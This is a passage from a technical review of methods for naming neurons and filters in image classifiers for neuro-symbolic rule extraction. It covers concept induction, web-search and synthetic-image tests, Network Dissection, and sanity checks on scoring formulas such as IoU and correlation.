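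Convolutional filters can become class detectors too. In *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025) assigned a few filters to each class and trained them to be active on every image of that class and inactive on the rest. In one version, they assigned the filters at random. Compared with NeSyFOLD and Elite BackProp, this training raised accuracy by 9 per cent and made the rule sets 53 per cent smaller on average. A filter that fully met its training target would detect its class, whichever object in the images the naming algorithm named it after.

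If this explanation is right, the most accurate name for the "food cart" neuron is "street", and the rule becomes "it is a street if it is a street". The reader would then see that the transformer has already classified the image and the rule only passes on the result. This would also be another reason not to measure interpretability by the number of conditions, because the shortest possible rule set has one class detector for each class and explains almost nothing about how the network recognises a street.

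### Whether the heatmaps belong to the neurons

Each neuron in NeSyViT produces a single number per image, so the naming algorithm has no feature map to enlarge. Padalkar and Gupta instead used attention-based heatmaps, which are brightest on the patches with the most weight. They give no formula for these heatmaps, which matters because all 128 neurons take their input from the same summary vector.

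If the heatmaps show only how much weight each patch had in the summary vector, every neuron has the same heatmap for a given image. Suppose one neuron responds to information about tiles in the summary vector and another to information about mirrors. For a photo of a bathroom, both would have the same heatmap, covering the tiles and the mirror. Their names could differ only because different images activated them most.

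This would also weaken the finding about neuron 106. A heatmap that highlights the bed would show that the transformer gave the bed a lot of weight in that image, but the neuron might also depend on everything else in the room.

Other methods can make a heatmap specific to one neuron. LeGrad, which Padalkar and Gupta discuss as related work, calculates how sensitive a chosen output is to each attention weight. If the chosen output is a single neuron, the heatmap for an image could differ from one neuron to another. Padalkar and Gupta don't make clear whether their own heatmaps work in a similar way.

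### Naming with multimodal models

Padalkar and Gupta suggest that people inspect the heatmaps themselves. This is practical because even the rule set for ten rooms has only ten neurons. A person would probably notice from the images that the "food cart" neuron responds to streets in general, even if the heatmaps were the same for every neuron. But someone who looks only at the bedroom images that activate a neuron most strongly will find a bed in nearly all of them, and can't tell whether the neuron detects beds or bedrooms. They would also need to see bedrooms without beds and beds in other places.

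Padalkar and Gupta plan to improve training so that each neuron responds to fewer things. They also plan to explore naming neurons with multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, and mention GPT-4o, from 2024. Such a model would not need photographs with every pixel labelled, and it could choose "street" or "tiled wall" even if no labelled data set contained those words. If it saw only the images that activate a neuron most strongly, though, it would have as much trouble as a person in distinguishing beds from bedrooms. The instructions would also matter, because a model told to name an object couldn't choose "street".

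Padalkar and Gupta do not seem to have published a test of this plan. NeSyViT is the latest work on Padalkar's *Publications* page, but the list is incomplete, since it leaves out the January 2025 work on class-specific filters.

Other researchers have used multimodal models to choose the words before forming any rules. In *Concept-RuleNet* (Sinha, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), one model lists the visual concepts in training images of each class, a language model combines these concepts into rules, and a third model, the verifier, estimates how far each concept is present in a new image. On five sets of images, including two medical ones, the system was on average 5 per cent better than earlier systems of its kind, and it reduced hallucinated concepts in the rules by up to half. *Think-Verify-Revise* (2026) notes that the models in this system are prompted rather than trained together.

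In *Concept-RuleNet*, renaming a condition could change the prediction. Replacing "bathtub" with "giraffe", for example, would make the verifier check for a giraffe. This ties the word to the condition much more closely than in NeSyViT, where `bed2` can be true of a waiting room without any check for a bed. But Concept-RuleNet can't repair NeSyViT's names, because its rules don't explain what the neurons in an existing classifier detect. The verifier can also be wrong. If it has learned that bathrooms usually have shower screens, it may report one in a bathroom that has none.

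## Testing names on new images: concept induction and synthetic pictures

If the "food cart" neuron detects food carts, new photographs of food carts should activate it and photographs of empty streets should not. The naming algorithm in NeSyFOLD and NeSyViT attaches a name without checking this. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) treats each name as a hypothesis and tests it on pictures from a web search.

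Dalal and colleagues' network sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as bathroom, skyscraper and street, and classified 86 per cent of its validation images correctly. They named the neurons in its last hidden layer, each of which produces one number per image. Of the 64 neurons, 50 responded to at least one image. They did not extract rules, but the same test would work for any predicate based on a filter or neuron.

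### How concept induction proposes a name

Concept induction searches for a logical description that is true of one set of examples and false of another. To build the two sets, Dalal and colleagues ran 1,370 photographs from ADE20K through the network and recorded each neuron's highest activation. A neuron's positive examples are the images that reach at least 80 per cent of this maximum, and its negative examples are those that reach at most 20 per cent. The images in between are not used to name the neuron. For neuron 1, which has a maximum of 10.90, the cutoffs are 8.72 and 2.18.

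A program called ECII then searches for the description. It uses the objects that people had labelled in each photograph, not the pixels. It looks these objects up in a hierarchy of about two million classes drawn from Wikipedia, so it can propose more general words than the labellers used. When it joins two words, as in "footboard, chain", the description applies only to images that contain both. This avoids the ambiguity of NeSyFOLD's joined names.

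ECII ranks its proposals by coverage:

coverage = (positive examples that fit the name + negative examples that do not) / all examples

For neuron 1 the best proposal was "cross walk", with a coverage of 0.994. A score this high can come almost entirely from the negative examples. If a neuron has 8 positive examples and 1,200 negative ones, a name that fits none of the 1,208 images has a coverage of 1,200/1,208, or 0.993, although it describes nothing that activates the neuron.

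The top proposal for each of the 50 neurons had a coverage above 0.96. The proposal "paper towels, jar" had a coverage of 0.999, but none of the 87 web pictures of paper towels and jars that the researchers tested activated the neuron.

### The web search test

For each name, Dalal and colleagues downloaded the first results from Google Images as target images and used the results for all the other names as non-target images. They used 80 per cent of the images to decide whether to accept the name and kept the rest for a statistical test.

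They count a name as confirmed if at least 80 per cent of its target images activate the neuron. The search for "cross walk" produced 233 pictures, and they used 186 of them at this stage. Neuron 1 was active on 165 of those 186, or 88.7 per cent, so the name was confirmed.

Only 20 of the 50 names passed. "Fire hydrant" failed badly, with 5.7 per cent. The neuron named "dishcloth, toaster" was active on 16 per cent of its target images and 39 per cent of the others. A method that used only the images that activated each neuron most strongly would have kept both names.

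However, the rule for confirming a name does not use the non-target images, so a neuron that was active on every picture would pass under any name.

### Three confirmed names

Dalal and colleagues repeated the test with ECII's second-ranked proposals, which were sometimes the same word as the first. These are three of the results on the held-out pictures. A central reservation is the strip between the two sides of a dual carriageway.

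| Name | Neuron | Target images that activate it (%) | Non-target images that activate it (%) | z-score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross walk | 1 | 91.5 | 27.8 | −11.94 | < 0.00001 |
| Building, dome | 0 | 90.5 | 78.1 | −2.83 | 0.002 |
| Central reservation | 43 | 97.5 | 89.9 | −6.05 | < 0.00001 |

All three names are confirmed and statistically significant, but only "cross walk" helps much in predicting what a photograph shows. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs show the named thing, so the chance that a randomly chosen photograph shows it is 10 per cent. If neuron 1 is active, the chance of a crosswalk rises to 27 per cent. The chance of a central reservation rises to only 10.8 per cent if neuron 43 is active, and the chance of a domed building rises to only 11.4 per cent if neuron 0 is active.

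The non-target figures make the names look somewhat worse than they are, because nobody checked that the non-target images lacked the named thing. Those for "building, dome", for instance, include the results for "skyscraper". But this can't explain all of the 78 per cent, because even if every picture from the searches for buildings, roads, crosswalks and slopes showed a domed building, more than 40 per cent of the pictures from the other searches, such as those for pillows, lamps and taps, must have activated neuron 0.

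The p-values come from the Mann-Whitney U test. It pairs every target image with every non-target image and counts how often the target image has the higher activation. If the name had nothing to do with the neuron, this would happen in about half of the pairs. With *A* as the actual share of pairs, *m* target images and *n* non-target images, the size of the z-score is roughly:

(*A* − 0.5) × √(12*mn* / (*m* + *n* + 1))

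Many tied values, such as zeros, call for a correction. For "building, dome", there were 63 target images and up to 678 others, so a z-score of 2.83 means that *A* was only about 0.61. With ten times as many images and the same *A*, the z-score would be about 9 and the p-value far below 0.00001, but the name would be no better. A tiny p-value shows that the name has some connection with the neuron, but even a very weak connection will produce one if there are enough images.

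For "central reservation", *A* was about 0.78, much higher than one would expect from the percentages in the table. Neuron 43 was active on nearly all images, but its activation averaged 7.4 on target images and 3.7 on the others. The name therefore gives some information about how strongly the neuron responds, but almost none about whether it responds. A rule that only records whether the neuron responds would lose most of this information.

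### What "active" means in these results

Other numbers in the 2023 paper contradict its captions, which describe the percentages as the share of images that reach at least 80 per cent of a neuron's maximum activation. For neuron 1, 80 per cent of the maximum is 8.72. Activations can't be negative, so if 91.5 per cent of the target images had reached 8.72, the average over all the target images would be at least 8.0, but the reported average is 4.17.

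The medians suggest that the percentages count any activation above zero as "active". In the main results, the median activation on non-target images is zero for every neuron that was active on less than half of them and above zero for every neuron that was active on more than half, as expected under this definition. A later paper by the same group prints many of the same percentages under headings that include the definition.

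(The appendix table with the three names also seems to have its mean and median headings swapped. It gives neuron 1 a mean of 0.00 on non-target images, which is impossible if 27.8 per cent of them activated it.)

ECII chose the names from images that activated a neuron above 80 per cent of its maximum, but the test counted any activation above zero. "Central reservation" might therefore describe neuron 43's strongest responses well and still be a poor name for "neuron 43 is above zero". A rule set has its own thresholds, usually between these two, so a test of its names should count a filter as active only when the rule set does.

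### Error margins

In *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) define a name's error margin as the percentage of non-target images (those without the named thing) that activate the neuron. They calculated it at four thresholds, then repeated the measurement on 1,050 photographs from ADE20K after paying online workers to add missing labels. The table gives the error margins for the same three names, with each threshold as a share of the neuron's maximum.

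| Name | Images | Above 0 | Above 20% | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross walk | Google | 28.2 | 6.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| | ADE20K | 21.5 | 16.4 | 9.8 | 2.9 |
| Building and dome | Google | 78.2 | 45.1 | 14.6 | 2.6 |
| | ADE20K | 26.2 | 5.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Central reservation | Google | 85.0 | 58.0 | 19.7 | 2.9 |
| | ADE20K | 44.9 | 34.3 | 14.9 | 3.8 |

Raising the threshold removes most of the false alarms, but it also removes correct detections. The published tables don't show how many, because they give the share of target images only for activations above zero. For neuron 1, we can make a rough estimate from the earlier paper. The neuron's maximum activation is 10.90, so the 40 per cent threshold is 4.36. Its median activation on photographs of crosswalks was 4.13, so it would miss more than half of them at this threshold. `not cross_walk(X)` would then be true of most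 pictures with a crosswalk, even though `cross_walk(X)` would rarely be true of a picture without one.

Dalal and colleagues also misinterpret the error margin, which is the share of pictures without the named concept that still activate the neuron. The neuron named "buffet" has a margin of 12.4 per cent at the 20 per cent threshold, and they take this to mean that at most about 12.4 per cent of its detections are wrong. The share of wrong detections can be much higher. Suppose 20 of 1,000 photographs show a buffet. The neuron will activate on about 121 of the other 980. Even if it detects all 20 buffets, 121 of its 141 detections (86 per cent) are wrong.

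This mistake could easily reach users. *ConceptLens* (Dalal and Hitzler, 2024) presents a tool that displays error margins alongside neuron activations. Someone who sees "buffet, 12.4 per cent" will probably read it as the chance that there is no buffet.

The ADE20K photographs were meant to show that error margins from web pictures hold elsewhere. They mostly do for activations above zero, since the error rates on ADE20K are usually lower. At higher thresholds the results are mixed. The margin for "cross walk" at the 40 per cent threshold is about six times as high on ADE20K as on Google, yet the paper counts it as confirmed because its p-value is below 0.05. At the 60 per cent threshold, 11 of the 23 confirmed names have a higher margin on ADE20K. A low p-value here suggests that the two collections differ, but only the percentages show which has more errors.

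The researchers counted how often several neurons with names related to skyscrapers were active together, and the result is directly useful for rules. Neuron 22 alone was active on 99 per cent of skyscraper pictures and 55 per cent of the others. Neurons 22, 54 and 63 were active together on 95 per cent of skyscraper pictures and 29 per cent of the others. When neuron 26 was included, the figures fell to 81 and 13 per cent.

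A rule with several positive conditions combines neurons in the same way, so it can be more reliable than any of its names. But the neurons' mistakes are not independent, which makes the gain smaller. If they were independent, the three neurons would have been active together on only about 20 per cent of the other pictures.

### Several names can pass

Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods for Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis*, put names from two other sources through the web search test. One was CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model trained on images and text to match a neuron with one of 20,000 common English words. The other was GPT-4, which received lists of the objects in positive and negative examples but not the images themselves. Together with the earlier results, this gives four names for neuron 3:

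| Name | Source | Target images (%) | Non-target images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night table | Concept induction, first choice | 90.4 | 56.7 |
| Pillow | Concept induction, second choice | 98.2 | 61.3 |
| Dresser | CLIP-Dissect | 95.3 | 66.2 |
| Bedroom | GPT-4 | 97.6 | 63.0 |

All four pass. The non-target images differ from row to row, so small differences between the rows mean little. The most likely reason all four pass is that photographs of night tables, pillows and dressers often show bedrooms. The test shows that the neuron responds to the kind of picture a search for "pillow" finds, but the pillow itself may not cause the response. NeSyViT's `bed1` raised the same doubt, and new images can't resolve it if they show the same surroundings.

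Neuron 1 has a similar problem. GPT-4 named it "Street Scene", which did about as well as "cross walk". The neuron was activated by 92.1 per cent of the target images for "Street Scene" and 29.9 per cent of the others. The non-target images that activated it included pictures from searches for central reservations, roads with cars, and fire hydrants. Dalal and colleagues suspected in 2023 that other parts of the road had triggered the neuron.

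Dalal and colleagues conclude that concept induction does best in the statistical test, with 19 distinct names validated, compared with 12 for GPT-4 and 5 for CLIP-Dissect. Counting neurons with validated names instead puts GPT-4 first with 25, followed by concept induction with 19 and CLIP-Dissect with 8. The second count is more relevant to naming the conditions of a rule set, because each neuron needs a correct name. But GPT-4 used "Kitchen", "Living Room" and "Street Scene" for several neurons each, and repeated names have the same drawback as NeSyFOLD's 15 "building" filters. Many of GPT-4's names are also close to the network's class labels, which fits the suspicion that late neurons detect whole scenes.

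All these results come from one network trained on ten kinds of scene. In *Evaluation of Concept Induction in Explainable AI Using Multiple Datasets*, Akkamahadevi, Dalal and Hitzler themselves describe the earlier evidence as a single example.

The test images also depend on which meaning of the name the web search matches. For neuron 62, the first name from concept induction was "sideboard", and only 21 per cent of the target images activated the neuron. The third name, "buffet", passed with 84 per cent. A buffet can be the same piece of furniture as a sideboard, but a search for the word probably also returns pictures of tables of food in dining rooms. The GPT-4 name for this neuron was "Dining Room", and 95 per cent of the pictures for that name activated it. If the neuron responds to dining rooms, "buffet" passed because the word has two meanings.

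### Pictures made from the name

An image generator can produce test pictures that a web search would not find. This is especially useful when a naming method can choose from a very large vocabulary, since no labelled data set will contain every word.

SemanticLens is one such method. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) collect the images that activate a neuron most and crop away the parts that contributed almost nothing to its activation. They turn each cropped image into a vector using a model such as CLIP, which represents images and text in the same vector space. The average of these vectors represents the neuron. In their experiments on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, 30 images were enough for a stable average.

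The score for a word is its cosine similarity to the neuron's vector, minus the similarity of a "null" vector that represents background or an empty text:

score = *s*(word, neuron) − *s*(null, neuron)

Suppose two neurons have these similarities:

| | "Bathtub" | "Tiles" | Null | Score for "bathtub" | Score for "tiles" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Neuron B | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

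A search for the neuron that best matches "bathtub" would choose A on raw similarity, but B scores higher after the subtraction. A's images resemble almost any text, so its 0.31 is weaker evidence of a match. The subtraction doesn't change which word best matches a single neuron, because it lowers each word's similarity by the same amount. It can still affect whether the neuron gets a name, since Dreyer and colleagues leave a neuron unnamed if its best match is below a threshold, an option NeSyFOLD doesn't have.

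Like ERIC's names, this score depends only on the images that activated the neuron most. The evaluation method CoSy instead tests a name by giving it to a text-to-image model and measuring how the neuron responds to the generated images.

A simple way to score such a test is to take the average activation on the synthetic pictures, subtract the average on ordinary control pictures, and divide by the standard deviation of the control activations. Suppose a neuron named "bathtub" averages 6 on synthetic bathtubs and 2 on the controls, with a standard deviation of 2. The score is (6 − 2)/2, or 2, which seems like good support for the name unless related concepts score about as high. If synthetic bathrooms without bathtubs average 5.8, for example, their score is 1.9, and "bathroom" explains the neuron's behaviour nearly as well.

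The main advantage of synthetic pictures is that researchers can make this second set. A web search for "bathtub" mostly returns bathtubs in bathrooms, and a generator may do the same if the prompt is only that word. But researchers can also prompt the generator for a bathtub in a field, or a tiled bathroom with only a shower. If the neuron responds to the bathtub in the field but not to the bathroom with the shower, the result supports the name "bathtub" over "bathroom."

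However, the generator can also make mistakes, such as drawing a trough in the field or adding a bathtub to the bathroom that should not have one. A low score could mean that the name is wrong, that the generator drew it incorrectly, or that the network responds oddly to artificial images. Dreyer and colleagues chose real images to describe their neurons because synthetic ones often fall outside the range of the training data. The web search test had a similar problem, since most of the crosswalk pictures that failed to activate neuron 1 in the published examples were computer-generated. Someone should therefore look at the pictures before trusting the score, and test real photographs as well.

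Ambiguous words can produce the wrong images from a generator as easily as from a search engine. For "central reservation", either might return a hotel booking desk instead of a road median. Neuron 43 would probably be active on the booking desk too, since it was active on about 90 per cent of images of other things.

### Concepts nobody thought to test

Both methods test only the names that somebody proposed. Suppose neuron 1 responds to black and white stripes. Pictures of crosswalks would activate it and most other pictures of streets and furniture would not, so "cross walk" would look like a good name. A photograph of a zebra would also activate the neuron and show that the name is too narrow, but nobody would search for zebras when testing a network trained on rooms and roads.

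Filter 1660, which responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers, would cause the same problem. The name "clock" could pass the test if the other images included no cauliflowers, because the filter would respond to nearly every clock image and few of the others. Adding more clock images would make the result look more certain without revealing the response to cauliflowers.

A better use of new images is to run a large, varied collection through the network, without choosing it to suit the name, and look at the pictures that activate the neuron but do not fit the name. If several of these show cauliflowers, "cauliflower" becomes a new hypothesis to test with its own pictures. This works only if the collection contains cauliflowers and somebody recognises what the pictures have in common.

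## How well scoring measures detect a wrong name

With a large collection of labelled images, a program can score every name in a vocabulary and keep the best, whereas someone who tests one proposed name at a time may never think of the right one. The winning name depends on the scoring formula, and several popular formulas can't distinguish a correct name from one that is much too broad or narrow.

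### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced the best-known method of this kind in *Network Dissection* (2017). They merged five collections of labelled photographs into one called Broden, which covers scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels. Bau and colleagues compared each filter with 1,197 concepts.

Their program runs every image through the network and sets the filter's threshold so that only the top 0.5 per cent of the values in its feature maps exceed it. It then enlarges each map to the size of the image and marks the pixels above the threshold. The score for a concept is its intersection over union, added up over all the relevant images:

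IoU = pixels both marked and labelled with the concept / pixels marked, labelled or both

This score takes into account the parts of an object that the filter missed, unlike NeSyFOLD's score of the same name. A filter counts as a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, the program keeps the one with the highest score.

That cut-off is low. Suppose a filter marks 5,000 out of a million pixels, and bathtubs also take up 5,000. An overlap of 385 pixels is enough for the filter to be named "bathtub", although 92 per cent of the region it marks lies outside any bathtub. The name still carries some information, since a random region of the same size would overlap by only about 25 pixels. Bau and colleagues used the cut-off to compare whole networks, and the networks' ranking stayed much the same when they changed it. The cut-off is less suitable for deciding whether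 to trust a single name.

The cut-off can also exclude correct names. With 5,000 marked pixels, a concept that covers more than 125,000 pixels or fewer than 200 can't reach an IoU of 0.04, even with the greatest possible overlap. A filter that responds only to walls might therefore not get the name "wall", whereas NeSyFOLD's formula assigns that name too easily.

Bau and colleagues showed paid online workers only the 15 regions where a filter responded most strongly, and asked whether a given name described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the workers accepted 71 per cent of the program's names and 91 per cent of names that people had written. In the first layer the figures were 37 and 82 per cent. These percentages leave out filters whose human-written names raters had already rejected, 62 of the 256 in the last layer.

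Another of their experiments shows why a network's accuracy can't replace such scores. They mixed the outputs of the 256 filters with a random rotation. This preserves all the information, so a network could still classify images exactly as before, but the number of different concepts that had a detector fell by 80 per cent.

### The best name in a limited vocabulary

A concept can outscore the other 1,196 in Broden and still be a poor name for a filter. Bau and colleagues show one filter that people had described as detecting horizontal lines but that the program named "crosswalk". They acknowledge that a filter will score badly if it detects something Broden doesn't include. The program will then leave the filter unnamed or, if another concept overlaps enough, give it the wrong name.

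Keeping only the top name also hides that some filters respond to several things. The filter that was active on 130 images of clocks and 120 of cauliflowers has an image-level IoU of 0.52 for "clock". That is 13 times the cut-off, although nearly half of the images that activate the filter show no clock.

*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) illustrates how much the vocabulary matters. For one range of responses, the best names had an average IoU of 0.077 with human annotations, 0.193 with a closed vocabulary and up to 0.276 with an open one. Most of the gain came from covering more of the neurons' responses. Coverage was 9 per cent with human annotations and 52 per cent with the best open vocabulary. Some of the difference may come from errors in the software that marks the objects for an open vocabulary.

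A more thorough search doesn't remove the limit. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) looks for the combination of concepts with the highest possible IoU, but the guarantee covers only the concepts and logical connectives that the method allows. The method allows "bed and not window" but excludes "not bedroom", because every "not" must accompany a positive concept. Yet "not a bedroom" was the best description of the NeSyViT neuron called `shower_screen1`. *What is Missing?* (2026) also covers neurons that activate when a concept is absent.

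### Two checks for a scoring formula

IoU is one of many scoring formulas. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, fitted 19 earlier evaluation methods into a common framework. Each method scores a name with a formula that compares two lists. One list contains the neuron's activation on every image. The other records whether each image contains the named concept, using either ones and zeros or probabilities.

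The methods differ in their formulas, the source of their concept labels, the images they use, and whether the lists cover whole images or single pixels. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend scoring a name on different images from those used to find it. Otherwise, the highest-scoring of a thousand names may have scored well partly by chance.

One study used two sanity checks to compare 18 scoring formulas. The missing labels test deletes each of the concept's labels with probability one half. This imitates a name that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats. The extra labels test adds the concept's label to random images until about twice as many have it. This imitates a name that is too broad, such as "animal" for a neuron that responds only to dogs. If the original name was right, either change makes the labels match the neuron less well, so the score should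 fall.

The "bathtub" filter is active on 250 of 1,000 images. One test deletes half the labels, which leaves 100 labelled images, and the filter is active on 75 of them. The extra labels test adds the label to 200 images chosen at random from the 800 without bathtubs. The filter is active on 100 of those 800, so about 25 of the new labels fall on images that activate it.

| | Original labels | Half deleted | 200 added |
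|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images | 200 | 100 | 400 |
| Labelled images that activate the filter | 150 | 75 | 175 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Recall | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Correlation | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

Recall is no help in detecting the missing labels, and precision actually rises when random images get the label. IoU and correlation fall both times. (Correlation here is Pearson's: the average product of the two lists' deviations from their means, divided by both standard deviations.)

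Oikarinen and colleagues use "precision" and "recall" the other way round. They treat the filter's activity as the truth and measure how well the name predicts it, so they call the share of activating images that contain the concept "recall" rather than the name's "precision".

Earlier tests of names have the weaknesses that the table suggests. Showing people a filter's most activating images measures only precision, as does NeSyFOLD's adherence test. The web search test accepted names based on recall alone, which helps explain why "night table", "pillow" and "dresser" all passed for the same neuron.

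### Which formulas pass

A formula passes if its score falls by more than 0.001 for over 90 per cent of neurons in both tests. It has to do this for real neurons and for simulated ones that match their concepts perfectly. The table gives some of the results for real neurons, averaged over eight sets from image and text models. The last column comes from a separate experiment with neurons whose correct names were known.

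| Formula | Fell when labels were missing (%) | Fell when labels were added (%) | Ranking of correct names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of a name | 98.7 | 0.0 | 0.67 |
| Recall of a name | 45.7 | 99.8 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 70.4 | 0.72 |
| Difference in average activation | 59.8 | 99.3 | 0.70 |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8 | 100.0 | 0.76 |
| IoU | 93.6 | 99.8 | 0.81 |
| AUPRC | 95.6 | 99.5 | 0.84 |
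| Cosine similarity | 99.5 | 99.3 | 0.87 |
| Correlation | 99.4 | 99.9 | 0.88 |

The last four pass, and so does the F1-score, which equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU) and therefore always ranks names in the same order as IoU. AUPRC summarises precision and recall over many thresholds. In the missing labels test, deleting labels at random is as likely to raise recall as to lower it, so recall falls for about half of the neurons.

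Most failures happen when the concept is rare. Suppose a filter is active on exactly the 50 images out of 100,000 that show a bathtub. If 25 of those images lose their bathtub label, precision and IoU fall from 1 to 0.5, but accuracy falls only to 0.99975 because the filter and the labels still agree on 99,975 images.

Inverse AUC has the same problem. It is the share of pairs in the Mann-Whitney test in which the image with the concept has the higher activation. In the example, the 25 unlabeled bathtubs are grouped with 99,950 other images, so they affect very few of the pairs.

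Because real wrong names aren't random, Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the checks with broader and narrower categories from WordNet, a database of English words. They describe the results as essentially identical. The same formulas did well, but some individual figures changed a lot. For example, one version of accuracy, balanced to give rare concepts more weight, detected none of the random additions but 65 per cent of the real broader categories.

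### Where IoU still goes wrong

IoU's average of 93.6 per cent includes one poor result. In the missing labels test on the final layer of a network trained to classify scenes, IoU fell for only 57 per cent of neurons, while correlation fell for 99 per cent. Deleting random labels lowers IoU on average, so many of the falls were probably smaller than 0.001, which would happen if IoU was already close to zero.

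IoU did much better on hidden neurons in the same network, at 99.8 per cent. But nobody knows the correct names of hidden neurons, so Oikarinen and colleagues treated the name with the highest IoU as correct. A name that already has the highest IoU will probably score lower after any random change, so this part of the test is too easy for IoU.

They also counted a hidden neuron as active only for the top 0.5 per cent of its activations. A filter in a rule set may be active on more than half of all images, and a name can then get a higher IoU by being too broad. For example, the neuron that the web search test confirmed as "building, dome" was active on about 90 per cent of the target images and 78 per cent of the others. If 100 of 1,000 photographs show a domed building, the neuron is active on 90 of those and 702 of the rest, which gives an IoU of 0.11.

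Adding the label to 100 random photographs, about 78 of which activate the neuron, raises the IoU to 0.20. According to the appendix of the 2025 paper, the IoU rises in this way when, among images without the concept, the number that activate the neuron divided by the number that don't is greater than the original IoU. Here that ratio is 702/198, or about 3.5. Correlation correctly falls, from 0.09 to 0.06.

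Correlation with the filter's ones and zeros is therefore safer than IoU for naming the conditions of a rule. But no single number can show whether a name suits a positive condition or a negated one. Suppose 200 of 1,000 images contain a bathtub. Filter A is active on 100 of these images and no others. Filter B is active on all 200 and on 200 other images. Both have an IoU of 0.50 for "bathtub", and their correlations are close, at 0.67 and 0.61.

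| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| "Bathtub" is wrong when the filter is active | 0% | 50% |
| "No bathtub" is wrong when the filter is silent | 11% | 0% |

Someone choosing a filter's name can use correlation to rank the candidates, but readers of the rule set need precision and recall separately.

### Neurons with known names

The last column of the earlier table shows how well each formula ranks correct names above wrong ones, where a perfect ranking gets 1 and guessing gets about 0. Oikarinen and colleagues scored every candidate name for every neuron. Most of the neurons came from the final layer of a network, where training assigns each neuron to one class, so its correct name is known.

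Correlation scored highest, at 0.88. Recall scored 0.80, close to IoU's 0.81, even though recall fails the missing labels test. A measure can do well here without detecting names that are slightly too narrow, as long as the candidate list contains few of them. Oikarinen and colleagues also warn that hidden neurons may differ from those in the final layer.

Cosine similarity did nearly as well as correlation, but it has the serious flaw that adding a constant to every activation can change its score, even though this makes no difference to what a neuron detects. When the researchers added 1 to every activation in one network, cosine similarity's ranking score fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while the other formulas' scores stayed the same. The researchers therefore recommend correlation, which subtracts the average first.

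Ground truth of this kind exists only for neurons that training has tied to a concept. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) makes the same point and evaluates hidden neurons by their mean activation rate, which needs no labels. Like the web search test, this measure would favour a neuron that is active on almost everything.

### Labels that are missing or wrong

Tests with synthetic pictures are especially likely to favour narrow names. Some control pictures may contain the concept without being labelled as containing it. These tests often use inverse AUC or the difference in average activation, which missing labels hardly affect. For the same reason, these measures can't detect that "black cat" is too narrow for a neuron that responds to all cats.

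Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring recall on generated pictures, asking people to judge precision on the images that activate the neuron, and combining the two into an F1-score. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) reports average activation on generated pictures, AUC and correlation together. It notes that a name with a high average activation isn't necessarily specific, because the neuron may respond strongly to many other prompts. Of these three measures, only correlation passes both checks, and it uses labels estimated by SigLIP, an image-and-text model.

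Human labels are better in principle, but they are expensive and contain mistakes. In a follow-up paper, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimated that paying three people to check one name for one neuron on a whole data set would cost about $600. Their online workers gave the wrong answer about 13 per cent of the time. If 50 of 50,000 images contain the concept, a worker with that error rate would correctly mark about 44 of them and wrongly mark about 6,500 others.

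The researchers accounted for workers' mistakes by calculating the probability that a concept was present in an image, given the workers' answers and how rare the concept is. If the concept is in 1 per cent of images, a single "yes" makes it only about 6 per cent likely to be present, while three "yes" answers out of three make it 75 per cent likely. They also showed workers more of the images likely to matter for the correlation, then corrected for this uneven sampling. Together, these changes reduced the cost of the study from an estimated $108,000 to $720.

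The best names in that study came from a method that describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". The weights can show how strongly a neuron responds to each concept, but they are awkward for a rule, whose conditions are only true or false.

### Naming as learning in reverse

A score from a limited number of images is an estimate. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) used an analogy with machine learning to work out how far the estimate can be from the true score. Training a classifier starts with a concept, such as "cat", and searches for a network that matches it, while naming a neuron starts with the neuron and searches for a concept that matches it. Both searches pick whatever does best on a sample, which can be something that did well by luck.

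Their guarantee makes two assumptions: that the list of candidate names is finite, and that the images are independent random samples from the population of interest. With a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, the measured scores of all the candidates are then within a certain margin of their true scores. For accuracy, with *n* images and |*C*| candidate names, the margin is:

√( ln(2|*C*| / *δ*) / (2*n*) )

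With 1,000 names, 10,000 images and *δ* = 0.05, the margin is 0.023, so the true accuracy of the winning name can be at most 0.046 below that of the best name. This limit is twice the margin because chance may have raised the winning name's score and lowered the best name's score. Using 20,000 names would increase the margin only to 0.026, while using four times as many images would halve it.

For IoU, *n* is the number of images that contain the concept, activate the neuron or both. The 1,000-image bathtub example has 300 such images, so with 1,000 candidate names the margin is 0.13. If the measured IoU is 0.50, the true IoU could be anywhere from 0.37 to 0.63. The guarantee is harder to apply to Network Dissection's original score, which counts pixels, because neighbouring pixels are far from independent.

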